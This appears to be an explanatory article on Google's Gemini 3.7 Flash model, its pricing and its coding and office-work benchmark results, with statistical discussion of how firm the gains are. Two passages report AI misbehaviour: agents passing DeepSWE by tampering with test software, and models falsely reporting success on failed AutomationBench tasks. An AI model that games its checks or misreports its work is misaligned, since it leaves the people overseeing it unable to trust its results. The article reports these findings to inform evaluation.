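# Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google's August 2026 model for coding and AI agents

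## Background: the Flash line and what Google released

Gemini 3.7 Flash is a large language model that Google released on August 13, 2026, for writing software and running AI agents. It belongs to Flash, the faster and cheaper line in Google's Gemini family. Google released it 23 days after Gemini 3.6 Flash, at half that model's original price per token, while customers were still waiting for the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro. The next Flash model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came out on September 2, according to Google's changelog for the Gemini API, the interface developers' programs use to access the models. Since October 8, Google has redirected requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

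### Tokens, agents and thinking levels

Software splits a language model's input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on everything before it. A common English word is usually one token and a rare one several; as a rule of thumb, three words make four tokens. Images, sound and video are also converted into tokens. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a documentation page for business customers, a million tokens hold about 8.4 hours of audio, or about 33 tokens per second.

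Most figures for a model's speed and price are based on tokens. Google charges more per token for what the model writes than for what the customer sends. The reasoning a model writes before it answers also counts as output, as Rojas (2026) noted of a later Google model in *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks*. Customers can therefore pay for a lot of text that is not part of the reply.

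Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an AI agent works toward a goal in a loop. The model chooses a step and requests a tool, for instance to run a test or open a web page. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. Google offers a ready-made agent, Antigravity Agent, that plans, runs code, manages files and browses the web inside an isolated Linux environment. An agent can also hand parts of a job to other agents, called subagents, which may run on a cheaper model.

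If each step of an agent's task had an independent 99% chance of going right, a 100-step run would finish without a mistake only about 37% of the time. For an agent, noticing a mistake and recovering from it matters about as much as skill at any one step, which is why much of Google's pitch for 3.7 Flash concerned how the model behaves during a task.

Developers can set how much the model reasons before it answers. Google's developer reference page, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, lists three thinking levels: low, medium and high. The model returns an error if set to "minimal", a lower level that Google's cheaper Flash-Lite model accepts. *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Google's July announcement of the preceding models, recommended Flash-Lite's lower levels for fast, cheap, high-volume work and its higher levels for jobs with several steps. Because quality, speed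 and cost vary with the thinking level, a test score is hard to interpret without knowing which level was used.

### Benchmarks and Elo scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, returns error messages, and limits time or attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the July model's model card (a short technical and safety summary), reports a score of 78.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, using the Terminus-2 harness. The same model could score higher or lower in another harness. Companies also choose which benchmarks to publish, so results from outside testers deserve extra weight. The outside tester cited most often below is Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines several benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index.

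Some benchmarks have no answer key. Whether one web page looks and works better than another is a matter of judgment, so the testers show two models' attempts side by side and record which one wins. From many such contests they compute an Elo score for each model, a kind of rating that began in chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated model wins:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

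Google's launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*, cites WebDev Arena, a web development ranking by the company Arena.ai in which 3.7 Flash scored 1588 and 3.6 Flash 1538. With a 50-point lead, the newer model should win about 57 of every 100 comparisons (1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)) ≈ 0.57). That is a real lead, but a developer who tried both models on a few pages could easily miss it. A 100-point gap would mean a win rate of 64%, and a 400-point gap 91%.

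Elo scores are meaningful only as gaps between models in the same ranking. In May 2026, Google reported a score of 1656 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional knowledge work. In July, it reported 1349 for the same model on the benchmark's second version. The 307-point drop reflects a change of scale, so it can't be used to judge the model.

### Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite

Google has offered Gemini in several sizes from the start. According to Google's post on how Gemini got its name, the first generation, in December 2023, came as Ultra, Pro and Nano, and Flash was added with Gemini 1.5 in May 2024. By the summer of 2026, the line-up for developers had three tiers.

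| Tier | Newest general-purpose model on August 13, 2026 | List price per million tokens (input / output) | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 / $12.00 | The most complex tasks |
| Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | $1.50 / $7.50 | Coding, agents and business workflows |
| Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | Simple tasks in very large numbers, such as document processing |

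Flash's list price is much closer to Pro's than to that of Flash-Lite, the tier below it, and Google tests Flash on work that would once have required a Pro model. Some press accounts describe Flash in terms that fit Flash-Lite better. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches Gemini 3.7 Flash for coding, AI agent projects* (2026) calls 3.7 Flash an "entry-level" model, and *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) describes the Flash models as the smallest versions of Gemini.

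Google dropped these tier names with its next generation. It released Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, followed by Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon in November. Hydrogen took over the Flash role from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it Google's "daily driver for agentic workflows" in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Carbon and Argon are for harder, longer problems and that Neon sits between Hydrogen and Carbon.

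### Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash

Google turned Flash into a line of agent models with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it released on May 19, 2026, at I/O, its annual developer conference. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.5*, explains that a model that writes quickly can get through many more steps of planning, coding and checking in an hour. Google said 3.5 Flash produced output four times as fast as other frontier models. It also reported that 3.5 Flash beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model from its flagship line, on several tests of coding and agent work, the tasks Google now cared about most. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the margin was small, 76.2% to 73.8%, and the Pro model was three months older.

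The examples in that announcement illustrate what "agentic" meant in practice. In one demonstration, two agents used the research paper on AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, to code a playable game in six hours. In another, one agent built a game while a second played it, and the two improved it in a loop. Macquarie Bank was piloting the model for customer onboarding, which required reasoning over documents of more than 100 pages, and the accounting company Xero was deploying agents to gather information for American tax forms. Google chose these cases and published no failure rates with them. On the same day, Google made 3.5 Flash the default model in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, and introduced Gemini Spark, a personal agent that ran on it.

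Developers complained that 3.5 Flash was long-winded. Gemini 3.6 Flash, released on July 21, was largely an answer to that complaint. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), based on tests before the release, found that 3.6 Flash scored 50 on the Intelligence Index, the same as 3.5 Flash, but that the average time per task fell from 2.7 minutes to 1.3. Google cited a 17% cut in output tokens on the same index. At an unchanged speed, that cut would have reduced the time only to about 2.2 minutes, so most of the improvement must have had another cause. Artificial Analysis credits faster output as well as shorter answers.

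Google reported better results for 3.6 Flash, including 49% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, up from 37%, and 63.9% on MLE-Bench, which covers machine-learning engineering, up from 49.7%. These gains are consistent with a flat composite score, since losses in other fields can offset them, but the flat score does rule out a broad improvement in ability. Artificial Analysis itself recorded a 72-point Elo gain on knowledge work, equivalent to a win rate of about 60%, and a three-point loss on a test of difficult academic questions.

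Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* described the July releases as part of an industry shift from setting benchmark records to offering the best model at the lowest price. Google launched 3.6 Flash alongside Flash-Lite and a security model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it reserved for governments and selected partners.

By August, Google was listing 3.6 Flash at 52 on the Intelligence Index, two points above the July figure. Testers sometimes revise composite indices, which may explain the difference. A comparison between 3.6 and 3.7 Flash should use scores from the same date.

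### The release of August 13

Gemini 3.7 Flash accepts text, images, audio and video, but produces only text. Its context window, the amount of material it can take into account at once, is 1,048,576 tokens, or very roughly 780,000 English words. A single response can be up to 65,536 tokens long, or about 49,000 words. Both limits are the same as those of 3.6 Flash, to the nearest round figure.

Gemini 3.7 Flash outputs only text, but that text can include code and requests to other programs. This lets the model search the web, run code, consult files and, in a preview version, operate a computer through its screen. One of Google's launch demonstrations showed a playable 3D game made from a text prompt, in which 3.7 Flash worked with Nano Banana, Google's image generator, to create the characters, items and textures. Another showed a set of animated web pages, for which 3.7 Flash directed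 subagents that used Gemini Omni, a video model.

*Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card, gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, the cutoff for the Gemini 3 family as a whole. The model might know one software library as of spring 2026 and another only as it stood more than a year earlier. Google DeepMind does not list the affected domains, so for anything recent it is safer to have the model search.

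Google called 3.7 Flash "our most intelligent workhorse model yet for coding and agents". "Workhorse" has no technical definition. Google had already used the word for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.6 Flash, and Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) used it for the whole line. In July, Google had described the Flash series as a "sweet spot of efficiency and quality" for running agents at scale. "Workhorse" has the same sense here, meaning the model a company would use for most of its work, where every call adds expense and delay. Google's claim therefore ranks 3.7 Flash above earlier workhorse models, but doesn't compare it with the strongest models from Anthropic or OpenAI. In the model card, Google DeepMind compared it with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Muse Spark 1.2, which are all similar in price.

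Besides benchmark gains, Google claimed that the model behaves better while it works, and credited developer feedback and unspecified "algorithmic innovations" for the release. It wrote that the new model adapts better to obstacles, asks what the user means when a request is unclear, follows instructions more faithfully, and puts more effort into planning and using tools. For example, a coding agent that adapts well will install a missing package or find a way around it when a test fails, instead of repeating the same command. When a request could mean two things, one question at the start can prevent an hour of work in the wrong direction. An agent told to leave a file alone also has to follow that instruction fifty steps later.

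Google promised that this discipline would mean "less manual oversight and fewer retries", but it published no figures for either. It mentioned favorable feedback from early customers, also without numbers. Its benchmarks mostly record whether the model got a task right, so they measure persistence and obedience only indirectly and hardly measure whether it asks questions at the right time. Google had promoted its July release for brevity, but the August model might well do better work by planning more and making more tool calls. Both use additional tokens, and customers pay by the token.

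## How much better it codes than Gemini 3.6 Flash

In its launch post, Google wrote that 3.7 Flash is better than 3.6 Flash at debugging and resolving issues, writes more code that is right on the first attempt, and builds more complete web apps from fewer prompts. Google supported its coding claims with test scores, though it gave no figures for how the model behaves during a task. Four tests are relevant to these claims. The scores here come from Google DeepMind's model card, which also covers Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

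| Test | 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | Sonnet 5 | Terra | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 65.3% | 48.6% | 53.8% | 69.6% | 54.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 43.6% | 34.4% | 42.7% | 41.3% | not given |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.8% | 78.0% | 80.4% | 87.4% | 82.9% |
| Code Arena, web development (Elo) | 1588 | 1538 | 1541 | 1523 | 1535 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash beat Gemini 3.6 Flash and Sonnet 5 on all four tests, and Terra on two. Some of these leads are large and others are too small to mean anything.

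### DeepSWE: long jobs in other people's code

DeepSWE, made by the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks set in 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. The agent receives a copy of a project and a written request for a change, and has 90 minutes to make it without internet access. According to *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, the median request is 273 words long and the median reference solution adds 612 lines. Datacurve had the tasks written from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. The research group Epoch AI points out that this makes it less likely that the answers were in a model's training data.

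The agent finishes by committing its work to the project's version history. Datacurve's software then extracts the change, applies it to a clean copy of the project and runs tests that the agent never saw. These tests check what the program does, so a solution can differ from the reference solution and still pass. Each attempt is officially scored as a pass or a fail, though the grader also records the fraction of tests that succeeded.

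Datacurve introduced the clean copy with version 1.1 in June 2026. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), the post announcing the revision, explains that this stops agents from passing by tampering with the test software. It also reports that most models' scores moved by a few points between the two versions, but Gemini 3.5 Flash at medium thinking went from 28% to 37% with no change to the model. That rise is more than half the gain Google reported for 3.7 Flash over 3.6 Flash, so only scores from the same version are comparable. Google's August figures all come from version 1.1.

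On that version the score rose 16.7 points, from 48.6% to 65.3%, which cut the failure rate by about a third. The previous release, 3.6 Flash in July, had brought a smaller gain of about 12 points. A chart that Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, posted at the launch shows Flash rising from 37.0% to 65.3% in three months. Terra remained ahead at 69.6%, while Sonnet 5 and Muse Spark 1.2 were more than ten points behind.

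Google calls DeepSWE a test of "long-horizon" work, but its horizon is an hour and a half, so a good score is evidence about jobs that fit into an afternoon. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a September 2026 benchmark that allows up to 20 hours per task, for jobs such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another language.

Google gave 3.6 Flash's DeepSWE score as 49.0% in the launch post and 48.6% in the model card. Rounding probably explains the difference. Datacurve's June results are in whole percentages, so 48.6% would appear as 49%, which someone could then have entered as 49.0% in a table with one decimal place. The 37.0% for 3.5 Flash on Kavukcuoglu's chart also looks like Datacurve's 37% with a decimal place added. Google made a similar slip in September and, according to Tenten's *Gemini 3.8 Flash Narrows the Agent Gap*, added a footnote explaining that it had first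 reported Claude Opus 5 at 74% on DeepSWE because of rounding. The discrepancy hardly matters for 3.7 Flash, which gains 16.3 points over the launch post's figure and 16.7 over the model card's.

### FrontierCode: changes a maintainer would accept

Code that works can still cause trouble for the people who maintain it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for maintainability. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built it with more than 20 developers who maintain open-source projects. These maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. Google cites the Main subset, the 100 hardest tasks.

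The model receives the project, a short description of the change, and the project's rules for testing, formatting and style. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an older coding benchmark. Cognition kept them short because a human contributor also has to work out what a maintainer wants from a few lines.

Each task has a list of criteria. Some are "blockers", which cover faults that would make the maintainer refuse the change, such as wrong behavior or edits to unrelated parts of the project. A change that fails one blocker scores zero. A change that passes them all earns a weighted share of the marks, with the remaining criteria covering qualities such as readability. Ordinary tests settle some criteria, and a language model judges others against written instructions. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they have to fail,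 since a test that passes on broken code can't detect the fault.

One published task shows how strict this is. A C++ project needed all its warnings to go through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the other lines directly to the error output. A user would see the same text either way, but the change scores zero because if a developer later redirected warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination.

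3.7 Flash scored 43.6% on this test, up from 34.4% for 3.6 Flash. The score is an average mark. A failed change earns nothing and a passing one earns at most full marks, so the share of acceptable changes must be at least 43.6%. 3.7 Flash led Sonnet 5 by 0.9 points and Terra by 2.3.

Comparisons between companies are less controlled on FrontierCode than on DeepSWE, whose public leaderboard uses one simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition runs models in several harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and reports each model at its best thinking level. Version 1.1 also scores a run as zero if the agent looked up the solution online.

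Cognition's *Gemini 3.7 Flash is now available in Devin* (2026), published on the day of the release, puts the model level with Sonnet 5 on the full 150-task set at less than half the cost. It adds that inside Devin the model did particularly well on narrowly defined refactors, which reorganize code without changing what it does, and that it kept its edits small and followed the project's conventions. This is one of the few developer reports with any detail, and it fits the score, since FrontierCode rewards restraint. But Cognition gave no figures for the refactors, and it was selling access to the model at a temporary 50% discount at the time.

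### Terminal-Bench 2.1 and its three scores for one model

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a job to finish there. Vals AI, an independent model-testing company, describes the grading for its own archived version of the benchmark, which has 80 tasks, many of them also in Terminal-Bench 2.1. One task requires the agent to save a machine-learning model under a specified filename. When the agent stops, the grader runs a set of tests, and the agent gets credit only if it passes all of them. The harness, Terminus 2, passes messages between the model and the terminal. If a reply is in the wrong format, the harness warns the model and lets it try again.

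Google DeepMind reports a rise from 78.0% to 85.8%, with Terra slightly ahead at 87.4%. The gain in points is less than half that on DeepSWE, but 3.6 Flash had less room to improve. The failure rate fell from 22.0% to 14.2%, again by about a third.

Some coverage in September gave 3.7 Flash 81.6% on this test, which would cut the gain by more than half. Google itself published that lower figure in Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, which compares the September model with 3.7 Flash. Google's launch table for 3.8 Flash, transcribed in Agentpedia's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), kept the original 85.8%. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* differs from both, giving 85.1% for 3.7 Flash and 73.0% for 3.6 Flash.

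A different harness or thinking level could produce such gaps, but Google Cloud specifies neither in its guides. Google DeepMind's model card for the later model, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), also omits them and refers readers to a separate methodology page. Google's other releases give some idea of the conditions. For the May launch, Google (2026) said it ran 3.5 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1 itself, using the Terminus 2 harness, and took other companies' results from the public leaderboard. Tenten reports that Google used Terminus 2 again in September and ran 3.8 Flash at high thinking on DeepSWE. Since 3.7 Flash defaults to medium thinking, a run at the default might well score a few points lower.

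A uniformly weaker set-up can't fully explain the gap, because it would have lowered both models' scores. The guide puts 3.7 Flash 4.2 points below the launch table but 3.8 Flash 1.4 points above it. More likely, the two scores for 3.7 Flash come from separate runs under conditions that Google Cloud left out, and readers can't tell from the guide which run better reflects what a customer would get.

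The safest comparisons use only figures that Google published side by side. The gain over 3.6 Flash is 7.8 points in the model card and 12.1 in the August guide. Subtracting August's 78.0% from September's 81.6% would give a gain of 3.6 points, but that mixes two sets of measurements. Gemini 3.7 Flash did improve on this test, but Google's documents leave the size of the gain uncertain.

### Code Arena: what people prefer to look at

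Code Arena, Arena.ai's web development ranking, is based on votes by people who compare two models' attempts at the same page or app. Google called it WebDev Arena in its launch post and Code Arena in the model card, but reported the same scores in both.

By the Elo formula, 3.7 Flash should win about 57% of comparisons against either Sonnet 5 or 3.6 Flash, 58% against Muse Spark 1.2 and 59% against Terra. Only 18 points separated those four models. 3.7 Flash did not have as clear a lead over all four in any of the other three tests.

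Ratings like these change as votes come in. Google Cloud's August guide lists 3.7 Flash at 1592 and 3.6 Flash at 1532. That gap is 60 points instead of 50, which raises the expected win rate by only one or two percentage points.

Voters judge what they can notice in a few minutes, such as whether the page looks good, whether the buttons work and whether anything is missing. They are unlikely to read the code, so a program with messy code can win here if it looks good, yet score zero on FrontierCode. The result supports Google's claim about more functional layouts and more complete apps. It gives little support to the claim about fewer prompts, since the rating doesn't count them. Google also said that the model closely reproduces a design from a screenshot, but it published no score for that.

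### How firm the gains are

A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample of tasks, and another hundred tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. FrontierCode Main is a convenient example because it has exactly 100. Suppose a model attempts each task once, each attempt either passes or fails, and 43.6% pass. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such a score and the model's true success rate, is then

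√(0.436 × 0.564 / 100) ≈ 0.050

or about 5 percentage points. When two models both have errors of this size, the error in the difference between them is about 7 points. The 0.9-point lead over Sonnet 5 is far smaller than that, so FrontierCode gives no reason to rank either model above the other. Even the 9.2-point gain over 3.6 Flash is only 1.3 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by that much nearly one time in five.

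Cognition's actual procedure is more precise because it runs each model five times and averages the results. This reduces the error to the extent that a model's success on a given task is due to luck. If the model had a 43.6% chance of solving every task, five runs would cut the standard error from 5.0 points to 2.2. If it always solved certain tasks and never solved the others, the extra runs would leave the error at 5.0. Real models fall between these two cases, so their standard error does too.

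Partial credit also reduces the error, because marks between zero and one are less spread out than passes and failures. If every acceptable change earned 80% of the marks, an average of 43.6% would mean that 54.5% of the changes were acceptable, and the error for a single run would be 4.0 points. But reporting each model at its best thinking level adds error, because the highest of several noisy averages is usually a little too high, and more so for a model with more levels to choose from.

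Comparing the two models task by task would improve the evidence most. Both attempt the same 100 tasks, and the hard ones are mostly hard for both, so much of the luck in the selection of tasks cancels out. If 3.7 Flash solved 44 tasks in a single run and 3.6 Flash solved 34, with 30 solved by both, then 14 tasks would favor the newer model and 4 the older one. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time, so the ten-task lead would be fairly convincing, though the totals alone left luck as a possible explanation. Google did not publish task-by-task results with its scores, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* includes the individual results of 68 systems on all 113 DeepSWE tasks, which is the kind of data a paired comparison requires.

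The 16.7-point gain on DeepSWE is strong evidence of improvement even without pairing. Assuming one run per task, it is more than two and a half times the standard error of about 6.5 points. Datacurve normally runs each task four times, which would reduce the error further. The margins of 1 to 6 points that Datacurve prints beside its scores cover only the variation between runs, so they understate how much the result might change with other tasks. The 7.8-point gain on Terminal-Bench is weaker evidence because, with about 80 tasks, it is only about 1.3 standard errors, much like the gain on FrontierCode. Terra leads 3.7 Flash by 4.3 points on DeepSWE and 1.6 on Terminal-Bench, but both leads are smaller than one standard error, so 3.7 Flash may be just as good on those tests.

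The evidence for a real improvement over 3.6 Flash therefore depends on combining the tests. Together, the three percentage gains are about three standard errors above zero, which would happen by luck far less than once in a hundred times. Code Arena, which relies on human votes and has no fixed list of tasks, also shows an improvement.

The agreement between tests is better evidence against luck than against bias, because Google chose which results to publish. Its May results for 3.5 Flash included SWE-Bench Pro, but the August card has no score on it for either model. 3.7 Flash's score of 60.4% appeared only in Google Cloud's September guide, which has no score for 3.6 Flash. Google may have had a good reason to leave the test out, since Lu and colleagues argue that it too often accepts wrong solutions and rejects correct ones. Google could also have favored the new model by running it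 at a higher thinking level than the old one, but that would not explain the votes on Code Arena.

### Rivals from the middle of the price range

Google compared 3.7 Flash with models that a cost-conscious customer might buy instead. Sonnet 5 cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, Terra $2 and $12, and Muse Spark 1.2 $1.25 and $4.25. These are sensible rivals for a model that Google sells as a workhorse, but the comparison doesn't show how far 3.7 Flash was from the best coding models.

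Google filled part of that gap three weeks later by comparing 3.8 Flash with two more expensive models. *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 and $25 and GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 and $20. On DeepSWE, Opus 5 scored 74.0% and Sol scored 72.7%, which puts 3.7 Flash 7 to 9 points behind. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 5 scored 89.1% and Sol scored 88.8%, and 3.7 Flash was only about 3 points behind.

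Gemini 3.7 Flash looks better against Datacurve's June results. Claude Fable 5 then led DeepSWE with 70%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 59%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were among the strongest coding models of the spring, and in August 3.7 Flash scored 65.3%, within the margin of error of GPT-5.5's score and clearly above Opus 4.8's.

Newer models have since scored higher. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a ranking that includes companies' own measurements, lists Meta's Muse Wonder Full first with 79.0%, a score from October. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 54.6%, also from October. Cognition has since replaced that version of the benchmark with FrontierCode 2.0 on its public leaderboard.

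## Results outside coding

Google promoted 3.7 Flash for office work as well as programming. Its best office-work result was on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, where it completed 30.4% of the tasks, up from 17.0% for 3.6 Flash. GPT-5.6 Terra completed 23.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 10.7%.

### AutomationBench: one request, many apps

Zapier, whose software links business apps, modeled the *AutomationBench* test on its customers' workflows (Shepard and Salimans, 2026). Each task places an agent in a simulated company with its own customer records, inboxes, calendars and spreadsheets. The agent receives one request and two tools. One tool searches the instructions for about 500 operations in 47 simulated apps, and the other sends commands to those apps. The agent has to find out where the information is and which command changes it. After at most 50 steps, Zapier's grading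 software checks only the data in the apps, not the agent's written reply.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* includes an example from sales. The agent must mark a closed deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The customer database holds three companies with nearly the same name. The spreadsheets contain two exchange rates and two customer tiers, and only the newest entries count, which makes the €120,000 deal worth $156,000 and Meridian an "Enterprise" customer. The agent also has to find the email with the notification rules, which require an additional message to the support team because Meridian's parent company has a critical case open. Three of the grader's six checks cover the update and the two emails, and the other three confirm that the agent did not notify the wrong teams. An agent that used the older exchange rate would score zero, even if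 it did everything else right.

The official scores are more precise than the coding scores because they come from a private set of 657 tasks, several times as many as the coding tests have. The standard error of 3.7 Flash's score is about 1.8 points. Its 13.4-point gain over 3.6 Flash is almost six times the standard error of that difference, and its 6.8-point lead over Terra is almost three times the standard error of that difference. When Zapier published the test in April, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 9.9%.

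With a score of 30.4%, the agent still fails about seven tasks in ten, and it may not report those failures. In the April tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro falsely reported success in 91% of its failures and Opus 4.7 in 72%. Models often processed part of a list but reported the whole list as done. Google published no such rate for 3.7 Flash, though the rate bears directly on the promise of less manual oversight.

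Gemini 3.7 Flash improved less on τ³-Banking, in which an agent handles customer support for a simulated financial company and must search a large, disorganized knowledge base. Artificial Analysis measured a gain of three points over 3.6 Flash, and Google Cloud later reported a score of 30.9% for 3.7 Flash.

### Why Artificial Analysis reports 62.7%

Artificial Analysis runs the same 657 tasks under the name AutomationBench-AA. In its launch-day tests, 3.7 Flash came first with 62.7%, more than double its score on Google's model card. It finished ahead of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 53%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with 51.2%.

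Most of the difference comes from the scoring. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) explains that Zapier's nearly 12,000 checks consist of objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. Artificial Analysis' headline score is the share of objectives completed without breaking a guardrail. Suppose an agent in the Meridian task updated the deal and notified the executives but missed the open support case. Zapier would give it no credit, while Artificial Analysis would credit two of the three objectives. If the agent had also emailed the wrong team, it would apparently lose that credit too. This would explain why Claude Fable 5 completed 73% of objectives in July but scored only 48.6%.

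The two scores for 3.7 Flash are therefore compatible. If the model behaved the same way in both tests, it earned 30.4 of the 62.7 points on tasks it finished and the other 32.3 on tasks it failed, for which it received a little under half credit on average. Half-finished work may be useful to a person who reviews it, but the lower score is more relevant to a company that wants to run the agent unsupervised.

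Other Gemini models also do well at this kind of work. In July, Gemini 3.5 Flash placed third on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* with 42.6%, and it had the fewest guardrail violations of the models tested, about one for every two tasks. Gemini 4 Neon now leads the live leaderboard with 79.3%. On Zapier's own leaderboard, Gemini 4 models lead in five of the six business functions, all but human resources.

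### GDP.pdf: expert questions about documents

Google cited GDP.pdf, a test of work with complex documents, on which the score rose from 22.0% to 34.0%. Surge AI built the test from professionals' own files and questions. According to Epoch AI's *GDP.pdf*, it has 100 tasks on documents such as manuals, wiring diagrams and blueprints, and each task has a list of criteria for a correct answer.

In Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, an answer must meet every criterion to pass. One example question was which types of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, involve mutations in a certain gene. Gemini 3.5 Flash met ten of the eleven criteria but failed because it listed a related condition as a separate type.

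Surge AI's own scores are much lower than Google's. *GDP.pdf*, Surge AI's official leaderboard, gives 3.7 Flash 23.8% and 3.6 Flash 14%. Google's scores for other companies' models are also higher. Its September figures, as Zeeb reproduces them, were 40.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37.0% for Claude Opus 5, compared with Surge AI's 30.7% and 24%. Google's set-up seems to add roughly 8 to 13 points, possibly because of how the software passes the PDF to the model. Reducto, which sells document-parsing software, reported that average accuracy rose by nine points when it also gave models a structured version of each file.

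Muse Spark 1.2 is the exception, with 16% in both Google's results and Surge AI's leaderboard. Google probably copied that score from the leaderboard. If so, the 18-point lead it reports for Gemini 3.7 Flash over Muse Spark is too large. The lead is about 8 points on Surge AI's figures.

Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 12.0 points higher than 3.6 Flash by Google's figures and 9.8 points higher by Surge AI's, a little under two standard errors in each case. Its 6-point lead over Sonnet 5 is less than one standard error, so the evidence for that lead is weaker.

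### Legal and financial work

Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, created the Legal Agent Benchmark, and Artificial Analysis runs its own version, Harvey LAB-AA. Google DeepMind reports that 3.7 Flash met 90.7% of the individual criteria, up from 85.1%, compared with 90.1% for Sonnet 5 and 85.2% for Terra. The main measure in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) is the share of tasks in which a model meets every criterion. Sonnet 5, which met the same 90.1% of criteria, did so in only 5.0% of tasks.

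A task described in LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) illustrates the gap. The agent reviews the contracts in a fictional $458 million takeover and drafts a memorandum for the deal team and the board. Harvey grades the task on 57 criteria. A model with an independent 90.7% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 57 about once in 260 attempts.

Real mistakes cluster, so the actual rate is higher. According to Google's September table, also in Zeeb, 3.7 Flash completed 8.8% of tasks, Opus 5 6.7%, Sonnet 5 5.0% and Terra 0.8%. The set has only 120 tasks, so 3.7 Flash finished about ten or eleven and Sonnet 5 six, too few to rank them with confidence. It is still notable for a Flash model to match Opus 5, which costs several times as much per token.

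Artificial Analysis has since changed the test. Its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination (an invented statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance), even if the work meets every criterion. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads this version with 20.8%, and no Gemini model is among the top fifteen results. The August scores did not include this check, so they are poor evidence that a lawyer could rely on 3.7 Flash to get facts right.

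Vellum reports that 3.7 Flash scored 59.0% in the September table on Vals Finance Agent v2, a test of financial analysts' tasks. That compares with 58.6% for Opus 5, 54.4% for Terra and 53.9% for Sonnet 5.

### AA-AnalystAgent: the same answer five times

Most benchmarks report a model's average success rate, but someone who wants to use its answers without checking them also needs to know how reliably it gets the same question right. *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published three days before 3.7 Flash came out, introduced a test of this reliability. Each model answers 80 questions five times each, using real spreadsheets and documents that range from government budgets to weather data. The headline score, pass^5, is the share of questions the model gets right all five times.

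3.7 Flash answered 60% of the questions correctly on all five attempts (pass^5), taking first place from Opus 5, which had 54%. The lead amounts to about five questions, so it could be due to chance. The model's consistency is more striking. It averaged 70.5% on single attempts, and if it had that same chance on every attempt at every question, its pass^5 would be only 17% (0.705⁵ ≈ 0.17). Its actual score of 60% means that about 85% of its correct answers were to questions it got right every time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 64% on single attempts but only 41% on all five, that share was 64%.

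This is the best independent support for Google's claim of fewer retries, though it applies only to questions with a definite numerical answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* leaderboard with 62.5%, having answered just two more questions than 3.7 Flash did in August.

### Work that judges compare side by side

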